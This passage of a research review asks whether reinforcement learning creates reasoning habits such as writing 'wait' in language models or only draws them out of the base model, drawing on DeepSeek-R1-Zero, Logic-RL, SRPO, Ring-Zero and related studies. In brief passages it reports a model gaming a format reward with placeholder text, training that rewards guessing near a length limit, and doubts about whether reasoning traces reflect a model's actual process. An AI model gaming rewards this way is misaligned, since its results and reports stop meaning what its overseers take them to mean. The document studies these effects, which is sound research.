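All of these accounts are retrospective, and most come from the weeks after OpenAI launched o1, when its researchers were promoting a new product. People also tend to remember a successful project as neater than it was, and podcast hosts are unlikely to ask about an intriguing trace from an experiment that later failed. Brown and Lightman aren't fully independent witnesses, because they worked together and Brown answered after hearing Lightman and began by saying that his story was the same.

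The interview is more believable because it includes details that people who only wanted to sell the model would probably have left out. Lightman volunteers that he had been wrong about what language models could do. He calls o1 "a funky model to play with" and says it is "absolutely not better at everything". Brown describes an internal debate about whether people would be disappointed.

Outsiders could also read a few full traces, which OpenAI published with the announcement, according to Understanding AI. In one of them, o1-preview has to decode a string of letters from a single worked example. It counts letters, considers anagrams, tries simple substitutions and abandons them, and finally finds that each pair of letters stands for the letter at their average position in the alphabet. "O" is the 15th letter and "y" is the 25th, so "oy" stands for the 20th, which is "t". In traces like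 this, the model does change course in the way its developers described. But OpenAI picked the examples, and a finished trace can't show how a model learned to write it.

In everyday use, OpenAI hid the traces and showed a summary written by a model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the traces useful for monitoring. Brown compares the decision to keeping a model's weights private. Willison, a software developer, objected to paying for reasoning tokens he couldn't see and building on a model whose workings he couldn't inspect. Without the traces, independent researchers couldn't count how often o1 backtracked, or compare the problems on which it did with those on which it didn't.

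OpenAI's own researchers could read the full chains of thought, but whether these accurately reflect a model's thinking is an open research question, according to the company's system card. Lightman took the words "this is wrong" as a sign of how the model was solving the problem. He may have been right, and in some traces the model clearly does abandon a wrong line of work at that point. But he was inferring this from text, and a model can write those words without the rest of its answer depending on them.

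### A similar moment at Google

Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5, has described an early result much like Lightman's. According to a summary of his conference talk by AI Engineer (2025), the model was given a problem that involved predicting integers. In its thinking text, it proposed a formula, tested it, found that it failed, and tried an alternative before answering. Google had trained the model by rewarding it for solving tasks correctly, which, according to the summary, doesn't require prescribing the steps in between.

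Like Brown's team before them, Rae's team started out unsure how much structure they would have to build into the reasoning. Both teams found that a general reward took them further than they had expected. Lightman was convinced by a test score and a new kind of reasoning trace arriving together, whereas the summary of Rae's talk relies on the trace and mentions no special-purpose systems that the new method had to beat.

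Google's experience is weaker as independent confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI had already announced in September 2024 that reinforcement learning could teach a model to recognise and correct its mistakes. McGrew says reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. A team that knows a result is possible will look harder for it and give up less easily.

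The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling "Thinking"*, a podcast interview with Rae, opens with the question of why reinforcement learning from correct answers had apparently started to work so well and so suddenly across the industry. The laboratories may all have copied the same good idea, or the base models may have improved enough for the idea to work, perhaps because their training text contained more written reasoning than before. Researchers can't decide between these explanations from interviews, but they can by experimenting on models with published weights. DeepSeek, which reported an "aha moment" of its own, released the weights of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

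## The case that reinforcement learning produces new behaviour

DeepSeek's researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by rewarding a base model for correct answers, and watched what it learned to write. That run is still the main evidence that reinforcement learning can create new behaviour, partly because they described it in enough detail for outsiders to debate. Other groups have since run similar experiments with smaller and larger models.

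Defenders of this view have the strongest case if they concede that reinforcement learning can't have invented words like "wait", since base models learn from text in which people say them and correct themselves. It may still have taught the model how to use these words: when to stop, what to check, and how long to carry on after a failure. During reinforcement learning, the model could learn this only from which attempts were correct.

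### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek's researchers used a template that instructed the model to reason about each problem and then answer, without specifying a strategy. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they deliberately left out any instruction to reflect, to see how the model would develop without one.

The researchers also decided against using another neural network to judge the answers, since a model in a long training run tends to find answers that the judge wrongly rates highly. This helps their case because a rule that compares final answers can't favour traces that merely look thoughtful, as a judge trained on human preferences might have.

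The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, with one answer per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the preprint of January 2025, and to 77.9% in the version that Nature published that September. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Training took around 198 hours on 512 chips. On MATH, a set of problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to about 90%. Because the model could already solve about half of the hardest MATH problems at the start, it produced plenty of successful attempts for training to reinforce.

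### Counting reflective words

To measure how reflection developed, DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal it and merged their suggestions into a list of ten, including "wait", "mistake", "verify", "wrong" and "check". The count of these words rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. But "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

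The overall count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the answers were also getting longer and the paper mentions no adjustment for length. If answers grew tenfold while the count grew sixfold, the words would have become less frequent. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long argument.

Answer length alone doesn't explain the rise in "wait" so easily, since the model hardly used the word for thousands of training steps. But the researchers doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, close to when the spikes began. Rechecking work uses tokens, and a higher limit lets the model do it more often without running out before the answer. The jump may therefore have come partly from this change, but "after step 8,000" is too imprecise to show whether the spikes or the higher limit came first.

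### The "aha moment" passage

The most famous passage from the run comes from a checkpoint partway through training. In it, the model is trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. A little later it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers called this an aha moment for them too.

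The printed excerpt shows the model interrupting itself and going back, but it doesn't show that the second attempt went better. The model squares both sides as it did before, and is about to square them again when the excerpt ends. The problem becomes easy when the long equation is treated as a quadratic in a, which gives a = x² + x + 1 or a = x² − x. Only the first fits the original equation, so the answer is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. The model may have found this later in the trace.

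### What changed in peer review

The preprint uses enthusiastic language. It describes the model's "self-evolution", says that the model "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", and refers to "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". The Nature version appeared as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's team responded to the reviewers by toning down the anthropomorphic descriptions and adding details, including the kinds of data behind the model.

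The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* says that self-verification and reflection "appeared to emerge organically", and its conclusion credits base models with "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". It also explains why DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero, writes differently. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person trace more engaging, so it had people and another model rewrite R1-Zero's traces in that style as training examples. The company warns that R1's vivid style mostly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

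The revision also says that the base model's training text came from web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The text included so much mathematics and code that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". This is a considerable concession, though its importance depends on what kind of reasoning the text contained. The base model is very unlikely to have learned to reflect by reading o1's traces, because DeepSeek gives the model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and OpenAI hid o1's traces anyway.

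Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs as examples. But he thought this wasn't needed to explain the results, because other laboratories' replications indicated that pure reinforcement learning could produce very high performance.

Another reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, was more critical. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, he points out that the training rewards every token in a successful attempt, including the dead ends. He finds it strange to train on outcomes alone and "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". He is right that rewarding a correct answer doesn't show that the steps were sound. But over thousands of problems, training will still make a habit more common if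 it raises the success rate even slightly, so his objection counts more against reading the trace as an explanation of the answer than against the claim that training changed the model's behaviour. His other point is harder to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning produces new behaviour. If every guess is wrong, the model learns nothing, so DeepSeek needed a base model that was already a decent guesser.

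### Replications find a gradual change

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. The answer is that Zoey is the knave. A program generated the puzzles and their answers, so the training set contained no reflective solutions for the model to copy. Accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and the average answer grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens in the first thousand training steps.

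The researchers looked for an aha moment and didn't find one. Words such as "check" and "verify" became slowly more common over the first 1,800 steps, without a sudden jump. The model was already reflecting on its work and exploring alternatives by step 10. At eight puzzles per step, it had seen only about eighty by then, which is hardly enough to learn these behaviours from scratch.

Xie and colleagues started their main run from a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of their results. However, they also tried the base version and found almost identical curves for accuracy, length and reward. Their most useful result for the creation view is that the training carried over to mathematics. Although the model had trained only on knights-and-knaves puzzles, its accuracy rose by 125% on AIME problems and 38% on AMC problems, relative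 to its starting accuracy. If it had only memorised a method for the puzzles, its scores on contest mathematics should not have risen much.

In *SRPO*, the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou (2025) ran a closer copy of DeepSeek's experiment. They started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model and used DeepSeek's template, and the trained model scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek's run on the same base model had reached 47.0% with about ten times as many training steps. The Kwaipilot team also saw reflection increase gradually during training.

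*SRPO* compared training on different kinds of problem, and its results are some of the best evidence that reinforcement learning shapes the behaviour. After training only on mathematics, the model gave longer answers, rechecked its steps, and began to reason step by step about programming problems as well. When it was trained only on programming, it mostly wrote the code straight away, and its answers to mathematics problems were shorter too. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference must have come from the training. In *SRPO*'s final recipe, which trained the model on mathematics and then programming, it also started to write code to help with mathematics problems.

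These runs leave little support for a sudden change. DeepSeek's evidence for one is the use of the word "wait" in one run, and its broader count of reflective words also rose gradually.

### One trillion parameters

If reinforcement learning brings out a base model's capacity, it should bring out more in a bigger one. Tang, Cao and colleagues, from Renmin University of China, the Ant Group and other institutions, tested this in *Ring-Zero* (July 2026) with a base model of one trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for any one token. They gave the model no human-written reasoning to imitate. As in DeepSeek's run, each attempt could earn a point for a correct answer and a point for its format.

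In the first of four stages, the researchers used an update rule that boosts rare tokens. Standard rules drop a token once its probability has moved too far in a single update, and words that begin a new line of thought are often rare enough at first to be dropped this way. The researchers' rule keeps the token but limits the size of its update. They also summed the training signal over all the tokens in an answer, so that a long correct answer had more influence than a short one. Finally, they raised the limit on answer length in steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000.

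The second stage used self-distillation. The researchers collected the model's own correct answers, chose the shortest for each problem, had the model cut whatever it identified as redundant, and trained the original base model to imitate the result. The third stage returned to reinforcement learning, but each answer's influence no longer depended on its length. The fourth stage taught the model to work within three length budgets.

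| Model and stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters, after first stage | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| 1 trillion parameters, after first stage | 89.1% | 84.2% |
| After self-distillation | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| After training with length budgets (highest budget) | 93.2% | 91.4% |

The 84.2% figure bears most directly on the creation view because the model had by then imitated no reasoning traces in this training, not even its own. It is well below the scores of the best models in the researchers' comparison, such as GPT-5.5's 98.3%, but those models' developers had no reason to avoid training on reasoning traces.

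The larger model also improved faster, scoring about 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while the 104-billion-parameter model scored about 72% after 5,200. The researchers also say they had to add a hand-designed reward to get structured traces and self-verification from the smaller model, and that the larger one developed both without it.

The smaller model seems to have had trouble finding good ways to reason, but it could use them once it had examples. When Tang and colleagues trained it to imitate traces from a first-stage model, apparently the larger one, it scored 78.0% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 65.3% when it learned by trial and error. DeepSeek had seen the same pattern with Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after imitating R1's traces and 47.0% after its own reinforcement learning. These results fit the creation view well, because they suggest that a large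 model can find ways to reason through trial and error that a smaller model misses. They fit the inheritance view nearly as well, because a larger base model also retains more of its training text.

### "Discovery" and "sharpening"

Tang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem at points early in the first stage. Pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They call the early period "discovery", in which the model learns to solve problems it previously couldn't, and the later one "sharpening", in which it becomes more reliable on problems it can already solve.

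The pattern suggests the two sides in a long-running dispute over pass@k may have been describing different parts of the same process. But even 1,024 tries can't distinguish a new ability from a very rare one. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰²⁴, or about 40%. If training raises the success rate to one in 200, pass@1024 rises to more than 99%. On a graph this would look like a new ability, though the base model could already solve the problem. The researchers describe the early gains as unlocking patterns that were "dormant during pretraining", and say that reinforcement learning can't supply a mathematical concept that the earlier training text lacked.

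### Five behaviours in the larger model

Tang and colleagues report five behaviours that they say the trillion-parameter model developed without supervision. The most familiar is self-verification. When asked for the volume of liquid in a horizontal cylindrical tank, the model calculated an answer, compared it with the standard formula, and confirmed it again by integration. The answer was right, and the checks didn't change it in the part of the trace that the paper prints.

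A second behaviour is structured formatting. On a probability problem, the model divided its trace into numbered steps with headings, then tested its formula at a point where the value must be 1. The instruction to "reason step by step" may have contributed to the numbering.

The researchers use "parallel reasoning" to mean that the model tries several approaches within one trace and compares the results, though the approaches still come one after another. In their example, a bride stands at a church entrance while her father draws ten red and ten white roses from a basket in random order. She steps towards the church for each red rose and away for each white one, and the question is how likely she is to enter. The model first wrote that she has to get ten steps ahead, which would happen only if the first ten roses were all red, a chance of 1 in 184,756. It later dropped that reading, which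 would have led to a wrong answer, and used a result about random walks to find the chance that she ever gets one step ahead. It answered 10/11, which is correct.

The fourth behaviour is anthropomorphism. The model wrote that it might be having "a brain fart", said it would "wing it" on one answer, and put the heading "Genius Idea" above a plan to flip the colours of one row and one column in a chessboard puzzle. Tang and colleagues think the model inherited these phrases from its base model, which learned them from internet forums in its training text.

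They call the fifth "context anxiety". When the model gets close to what seems to be its length limit, it abandons its working and guesses. In one problem, the model had to count the triangles in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal drawn in. After some attempts at counting, it wrote that "given the time I've invested" it would make an educated guess, and answered 20, which counts only the smallest triangles. The correct answer is 110. A horizontal line and a vertical line form a triangle with the diagonal unless all three meet at one point, so each of the 11 horizontal lines forms a triangle with 10 of the 11 vertical lines.

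Context anxiety, in which a model guesses more as it nears the length limit on its answers, is potentially the best example for the creation view. The wording may well come from people who ran out of time in exams, but the base model's training text can't have included the limit that Tang and colleagues later set. A model that guesses more near that particular limit must have learned this from reinforcement learning. However, the only evidence Tang and colleagues present is one trace and their description of the pattern. A plot of guesses against trace length, before and after they raised the limit, would be much more convincing.

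### What the developers built in

The reward explains context anxiety quite well. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen attempts at a problem run out of room and score 0, while the other stops early, guesses wrongly and earns the point for using the required format. Under the GRPO formula, that attempt's advantage is +3.87, so the update makes giving up and guessing more likely, even though nobody intended to reward this.

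Format rewards also shape traces in less obvious ways. Early in the *Logic-RL* project, the model could earn the format reward while skipping the reasoning or writing "thinking process here" instead. Xie and colleagues kept tightening the rule until they considered it nearly impossible to cheat. The resulting rule required some written reasoning but didn't specify checking or backtracking.

The developers' choices also explain much of the growth in length. Tang and colleagues compared two ways of weighting answers on their 104-billion-parameter model. Traces grew when long answers had more influence, but stayed the same length when every answer had equal influence. They chose to give long answers more influence in the first stage because base models tend to write short answers. Traces also grew on easy problems that the model already solved at the first attempt, and a limit of 32,000 tokens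 produced answers nearly twice as long as a limit of 16,000, with very little extra reward. These results, and the length bias that critics have found in GRPO, make it hard to accept *DeepSeek-R1*'s original description of longer thinking as "an intrinsic development within the model".

Self-distillation makes the later results harder to interpret. The researchers picked out the model's best traces, had them edited, and trained the base model on them. After that, the model was imitating examples, even though no person had written them. Tang and colleagues don't say which stage each printed trace comes from, so the editing may explain the style of some of the tidier ones.

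The reasoning in *Ring-Zero* is also more likely than DeepSeek's to have been inherited from the base model's training data. DeepSeek-V3-Base's knowledge cutoff came before the release of o1. The base model for *Ring-Zero* is newer, and by the time it was built, long reasoning traces from R1 and its imitators had probably spread widely on the web.

### The senses of "emergent" that survive

The best-supported claim is that training didn't directly reward the behaviour. DeepSeek, Kuaishou and Tang's group (for its larger model) all rewarded answers and format, and each model came to check its work more. The claim doesn't apply to longer traces, which Tang's group encouraged through the loss, or to context anxiety, which the format point rewarded.

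The behaviour was also new in the sense that nobody demonstrated it during the reinforcement learning, at least for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the first stage of *Ring-Zero*. The stricter claim that no earlier text contained the behaviour is almost certainly false, and DeepSeek's own description of its data is evidence against it.

DeepSeek's researchers were looking for new ways of reasoning, so reflection itself wasn't emergent in the sense that nobody was looking for it. The swearing and the strategic guessing probably were emergent in that sense. The claim that new behaviour appeared suddenly has the least support.

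It is still unclear whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour from smaller models. Tang and colleagues saw self-verification develop unaided in a model with one trillion parameters but not in one with 104 billion. However, they compared only two models, and the 7-billion-parameter model in *Logic-RL* was verifying its work by step 10 of training. Size therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the *Logic-RL* model's earlier training is the obvious other factor to investigate.

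## The case that the behaviour was already in the training data

In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek first described R1-Zero, Liu and colleagues tested its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not been through any reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 problems from MATH, using DeepSeek's own template, and read its answers. In an answer about a long sum of sines, the model wrote "Aha! I can use this" and tried a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

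People put stage directions like "awkward silence" between asterisks in online chats, so the model probably learned the phrase from web text. Some researchers think the rest of the behaviour also came from the training data.

### Reflection at "epoch 0"

The same group had made this argument about other models in an earlier blog post. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested several families of base models and found reflective phrases in the output of all of them except Llama 3. They joked that the aha moment comes at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning starts. The phrases appeared even in the Qwen2.5 models, which several groups had used to reproduce DeepSeek's result. If a base model already produces such phrases, an aha moment later in its training is weak evidence of anything new. But the post didn't cover DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1-Zero could still have been different.

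To measure how often base models reflect, Liu and colleagues collected 40,000 answers from each model, eight per problem at each of ten temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model picks tokens). They searched the answers for 15 phrases, such as "recheck" and "think again", and also had GPT-4o-mini classify each answer. Both methods made mistakes. The search flagged an answer containing "increase k and check again", which was only an instruction to try the next number. GPT-4o-mini flagged an answer in which the model tested 496, found that it wasn't a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492. The researchers therefore counted an answer as reflective only if both methods agreed.

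They report that DeepSeek-V3-Base produced "a decent amount" of reflection, and they chart the count but don't give the number in the text. They count a problem if any of its eight answers is reflective, which makes reflection look common. If one answer in twenty were reflective, about a third of the problems would count. They also left "wait" off the list of words they searched for because it caused too many false positives, so the count excludes the word whose use DeepSeek saw spike during R1-Zero's training.

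Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models preferred "think again", and DeepSeek's models never wrote "re-evaluate". The researchers suspect these differences come from each developer's training data.

R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers weren't reliably more accurate. The researchers took problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the problems, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Because the comparison is within each problem, differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the result, but a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly. Reflection could then rescue some attempts even if reflective answers were less accurate overall. The researchers also acknowledge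 that reflection might have helped R1-Zero explore during training, which they didn't test.

### Drawing the habit out of a base model

If base models have a hidden capacity to reflect, researchers should be able to bring it out without further training. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, tried this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, it wrote a reflective phrase in only 0.6% of its answers. The researchers took traces from a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, cut each one just before the word "wait", and had the base model continue it. The base model then wrote a reflective phrase 18.6% of the time, while the model that had written the traces did so almost always.

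The result shows that how often the base model reflects depends heavily on the preceding text. But base models are good at imitating style, and the borrowed traces were chatty, with openings like "Okay, so I need to convert". Some of the increase may therefore be imitation. The base model also failed to reflect in more than 80% of the places where the other model had.

Zhu and colleagues then looked at hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes at each token. They compared the states just before a reflective word with the states at identical tokens, often full stops, where no reflection followed. In both models the two groups were clearly separate. The researchers subtracted the average of one group from the average of the other to get a direction associated with reflection, and pushed the model's hidden states along it while the model worked.

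With this push, and no change to its weights, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH-500 and from 3.9% to 16.1% on the 2024 AIME. Its answers to MATH-500 roughly doubled in length, but length alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers forced the model to continue by adding "wait" to the end of short answers, its answers became even longer and its score rose to only 46.0%. The push slightly lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions.

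This is the best evidence that a base model contains something useful that it rarely uses. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds and strengthens the same thing, because the comparison models had learned by imitating traces.

### Why answers grew longer

DeepSeek's researchers had also pointed to R1-Zero's increasingly long answers as a sign of developing thought. Liu and colleagues offer a duller explanation for part of this, which is GRPO's division by answer length:

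weight of each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

With the advantages from the earlier group of eight attempts, the weights for answers of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens are:

| Answer | Length in tokens | Weight of each token, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | +1.73 |
| Correct | 4,000 | +0.43 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | −0.14 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in the short one, so the model's remaining mistakes tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the effect favours short ones. Neither effect depends on whether the extra text was useful.

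Liu and colleagues found that five popular open-source versions of PPO, an older training method, make the same mistake as GRPO of dividing by length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

Their corrected method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a fixed number instead of the answer's length, so each token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens therefore has four times as much total influence as one of 1,000. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. In a group of eight answers, that step boosts a problem with one correct answer about 50% more than a problem with four.

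The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method, rewarding only correct answers. Answers got longer under both methods as the reward rose, but after it levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO. Since answers also grew under Dr. GRPO, which corrects the bias, the bias didn't cause all of the growth.

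The bias probably explains even less of what happened to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues measured average answer lengths, in characters, before and after its training:

| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the bias had been the main cause, wrong answers should have grown faster than correct ones, but both grew at the same rate. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solved most of the problems its base model had got wrong, and its remaining errors were on harder problems. A habit encouraged by wrong answers could also spread to correct ones, because an answer is marked right or wrong only after it is finished. Even so, the formula favours short correct answers, and R1-Zero's correct answers became eight times as long. Something else must have made longer answers worthwhile,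 and longer calculations or more checking are obvious candidates.

### Changing the text before the training

Researchers can also test the inheritance view by changing a model's earlier training data while keeping the reinforcement learning the same. Liu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model that was weak at mathematics. They trained one version on additional mathematical web text, and another on that text followed by questions joined to their answers. They then trained both versions and the original model with Dr. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

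| Starting model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With mathematical text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With mathematical text and worked answers | 0.1% | 20.7% |

The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved scores much more for the models that had already been trained on more mathematics. The model that ended with the highest score had started with the lowest, so a base model's initial score can badly understate the abilities that reinforcement learning can build on. The experiment measured accuracy but did not directly measure reflection.

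Prompting can hide an ability as well. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B model averaged 7.9% on the same benchmarks with DeepSeek's template and 33.1% with no template. Reinforcement learning brought it to around 40% from either starting point. A researcher who began with DeepSeek's template would see an improvement of about 32 points, most of which only recovered the performance lost by using the template.

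### Where "wait" came from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait". They sampled answers to MATH-500 from 120 models and, where developers had released checkpoints, from successive stages of training. They counted a model as writing "wait" if it used the word at least once per 20,000 tokens on average.

| Training | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
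|---|---|---|
| Zero RL, from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Imitating reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Later training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The 18 zero-RL runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the models from 17 of the runs still almost never wrote "wait". In one run that began with Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the final model wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. When DeepSeek trained the same base model to imitate R1's traces, the resulting model wrote "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. Since both started from the same base model, the traces are the most likely source of the word.

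The gains in accuracy overstate how much the models improved, because some of the base models scored badly only under the prompts used to test them. Kou and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before reinforcement learning and 76.0% afterwards. Liu and colleagues had measured the same base model at 69.0% on the same test without a template, although they also sampled its answers differently. The true gain may be closer to 7 points than to 59. If the models learned less in these runs than they appeared to, it is less surprising that they developed no new habits of reasoning.

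OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the clearest history because its developers released checkpoints from every stage. The 7-billion-parameter version wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main part of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. The mid-training data included reasoning traces, which the developers had added to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. In a blind check of 27 uses from each stage, human readers judged two of the earlier uses and 15 of the later ones to be reflective.

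The model also learned to do mathematics during mid-training, going from 0.1% to 35.7% on MATH-500. A model that can hardly attempt a problem has little to reconsider, so it might have started using "wait" because it had become able to solve problems, not because it had trained on the traces. The Qwen models make this unlikely, because many of them solved a good share of the problems without using the word. Still, Kou and colleagues say their evidence shows the stage of training at which the change happened but can't tie it to particular examples. To establish the cause, someone would have to repeat OLMo-3's mid-training without the traces.

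### The run that did produce the word

General-Reasoner, which applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base, was the exception among the 18 runs. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. The trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, over a hundred times as often, though the base model's rate is very rough because it is based on one occurrence. The trained model mostly used the word to begin real corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine."

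Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was latent in the base model. Qwen's developers had increased the share of reasoning and synthetic text in part of its pretraining, but it isn't clear whether that text included reasoning traces. The explanation is plausible, and a single occurrence is enough to make it possible. If the base model's answers averaged 500 tokens, about one in 870 would contain the word, so a training run that sampled 100,000 answers would include over a hundred answers with the word.

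But latent behaviour in the base model can't explain why this run differed from the others. The same project's recipe left a larger Qwen3 model just below the threshold, at 0.04. When Kou and colleagues ran their own reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate climbed to 0.08 early on and fell back to 0.03. The inheritance view also becomes impossible to refute if researchers can call any behaviour latent after it appears. To make predictions, it needs a measurement of the base model, taken in advance, that shows which habits will grow.

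### What reinforcement learning does to an inherited word

OLMo-3 already used the word "wait" before reinforcement learning, which then made it more frequent. In the version that its developers trained directly from the base model, "wait" rose from 4.9 uses per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0, and ended at 12.4. On one problem, the base model used it 10 times and the final model 36 times. Some of the later uses served no purpose, such as "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

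Other recipes had quite different effects. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The rate fell to 0.81 times its initial level, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times that level at the same point in the developers' run.

In another experiment, the researchers taught the word "wait" to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't otherwise write it, by training the model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait,". The model then used the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. The researchers predicted that reinforcement learning would increase this rate. After 400 steps, the word had disappeared from a sample of more than 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the model's answers had been reaching the length limit before reinforcement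 learning, so the limit might have penalised wordy habits. But the word also disappeared when the researchers raised the limit.

In the planted solutions, "Wait," only opened sentences, and it may have disappeared because it served no purpose. A habit of real checking might have survived. Either way, having the word in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using it.

### Testing whether "wait" signals an error

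A model that writes "wait" more often may have become better at detecting errors, or it may just write "wait" more often whether or not there is an error. To find out which, Kou and colleagues prepared pairs of partial solutions, one with only correct steps and the other a copy with a single arithmetic error. They had the model continue both and recorded whether a revision marker such as "wait" appeared within two sentences.

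The hit rate is the share of solutions with an error that the model follows with a marker. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that it follows with one. A model could raise its hit rate to 100% by always writing "wait", so the researchers combined the two rates in a measure called d′ (d-prime), which comes from the study of perception:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A model that writes "wait" equally often with and without an error has a d′ of 0.

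For "wait" alone, OLMo-3 had a hit rate of 73.7% and a false-alarm rate of 25.4% after reinforcement learning:

d′ = z(0.737) − z(0.254) = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29

Before reinforcement learning, the rates were 47.1% and 19.9%, which give a d′ of 0.77. Afterwards, the model was more likely to write "wait" in general, but the increase was much larger after errors. The researchers had expected the word to lose its connection with errors as it became more common, and they report that they were wrong.

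This finding fits the creation view surprisingly well, at least the version in which reinforcement learning teaches models when to use such words. In OLMo-3, the word came from mid-training, and reinforcement learning made it a better signal of error. However, the test used only arithmetic slips, and a model that notices a slip may still fail to fix it. The improvement was also smaller when reinforcement learning followed training on worked examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, d′ for any revision marker rose from 0.82 to 1.02 after such training, compared with a rise from 0.57 to 1.09 when reinforcement learning started directly from the base model.

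### A word and a behaviour

The obvious objection to the study of "wait" is that a model can check its work without writing the word. Like the small Qwen model in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, the models from the 17 runs that stayed almost free of "wait" may have done more checking than their use of the word suggests.

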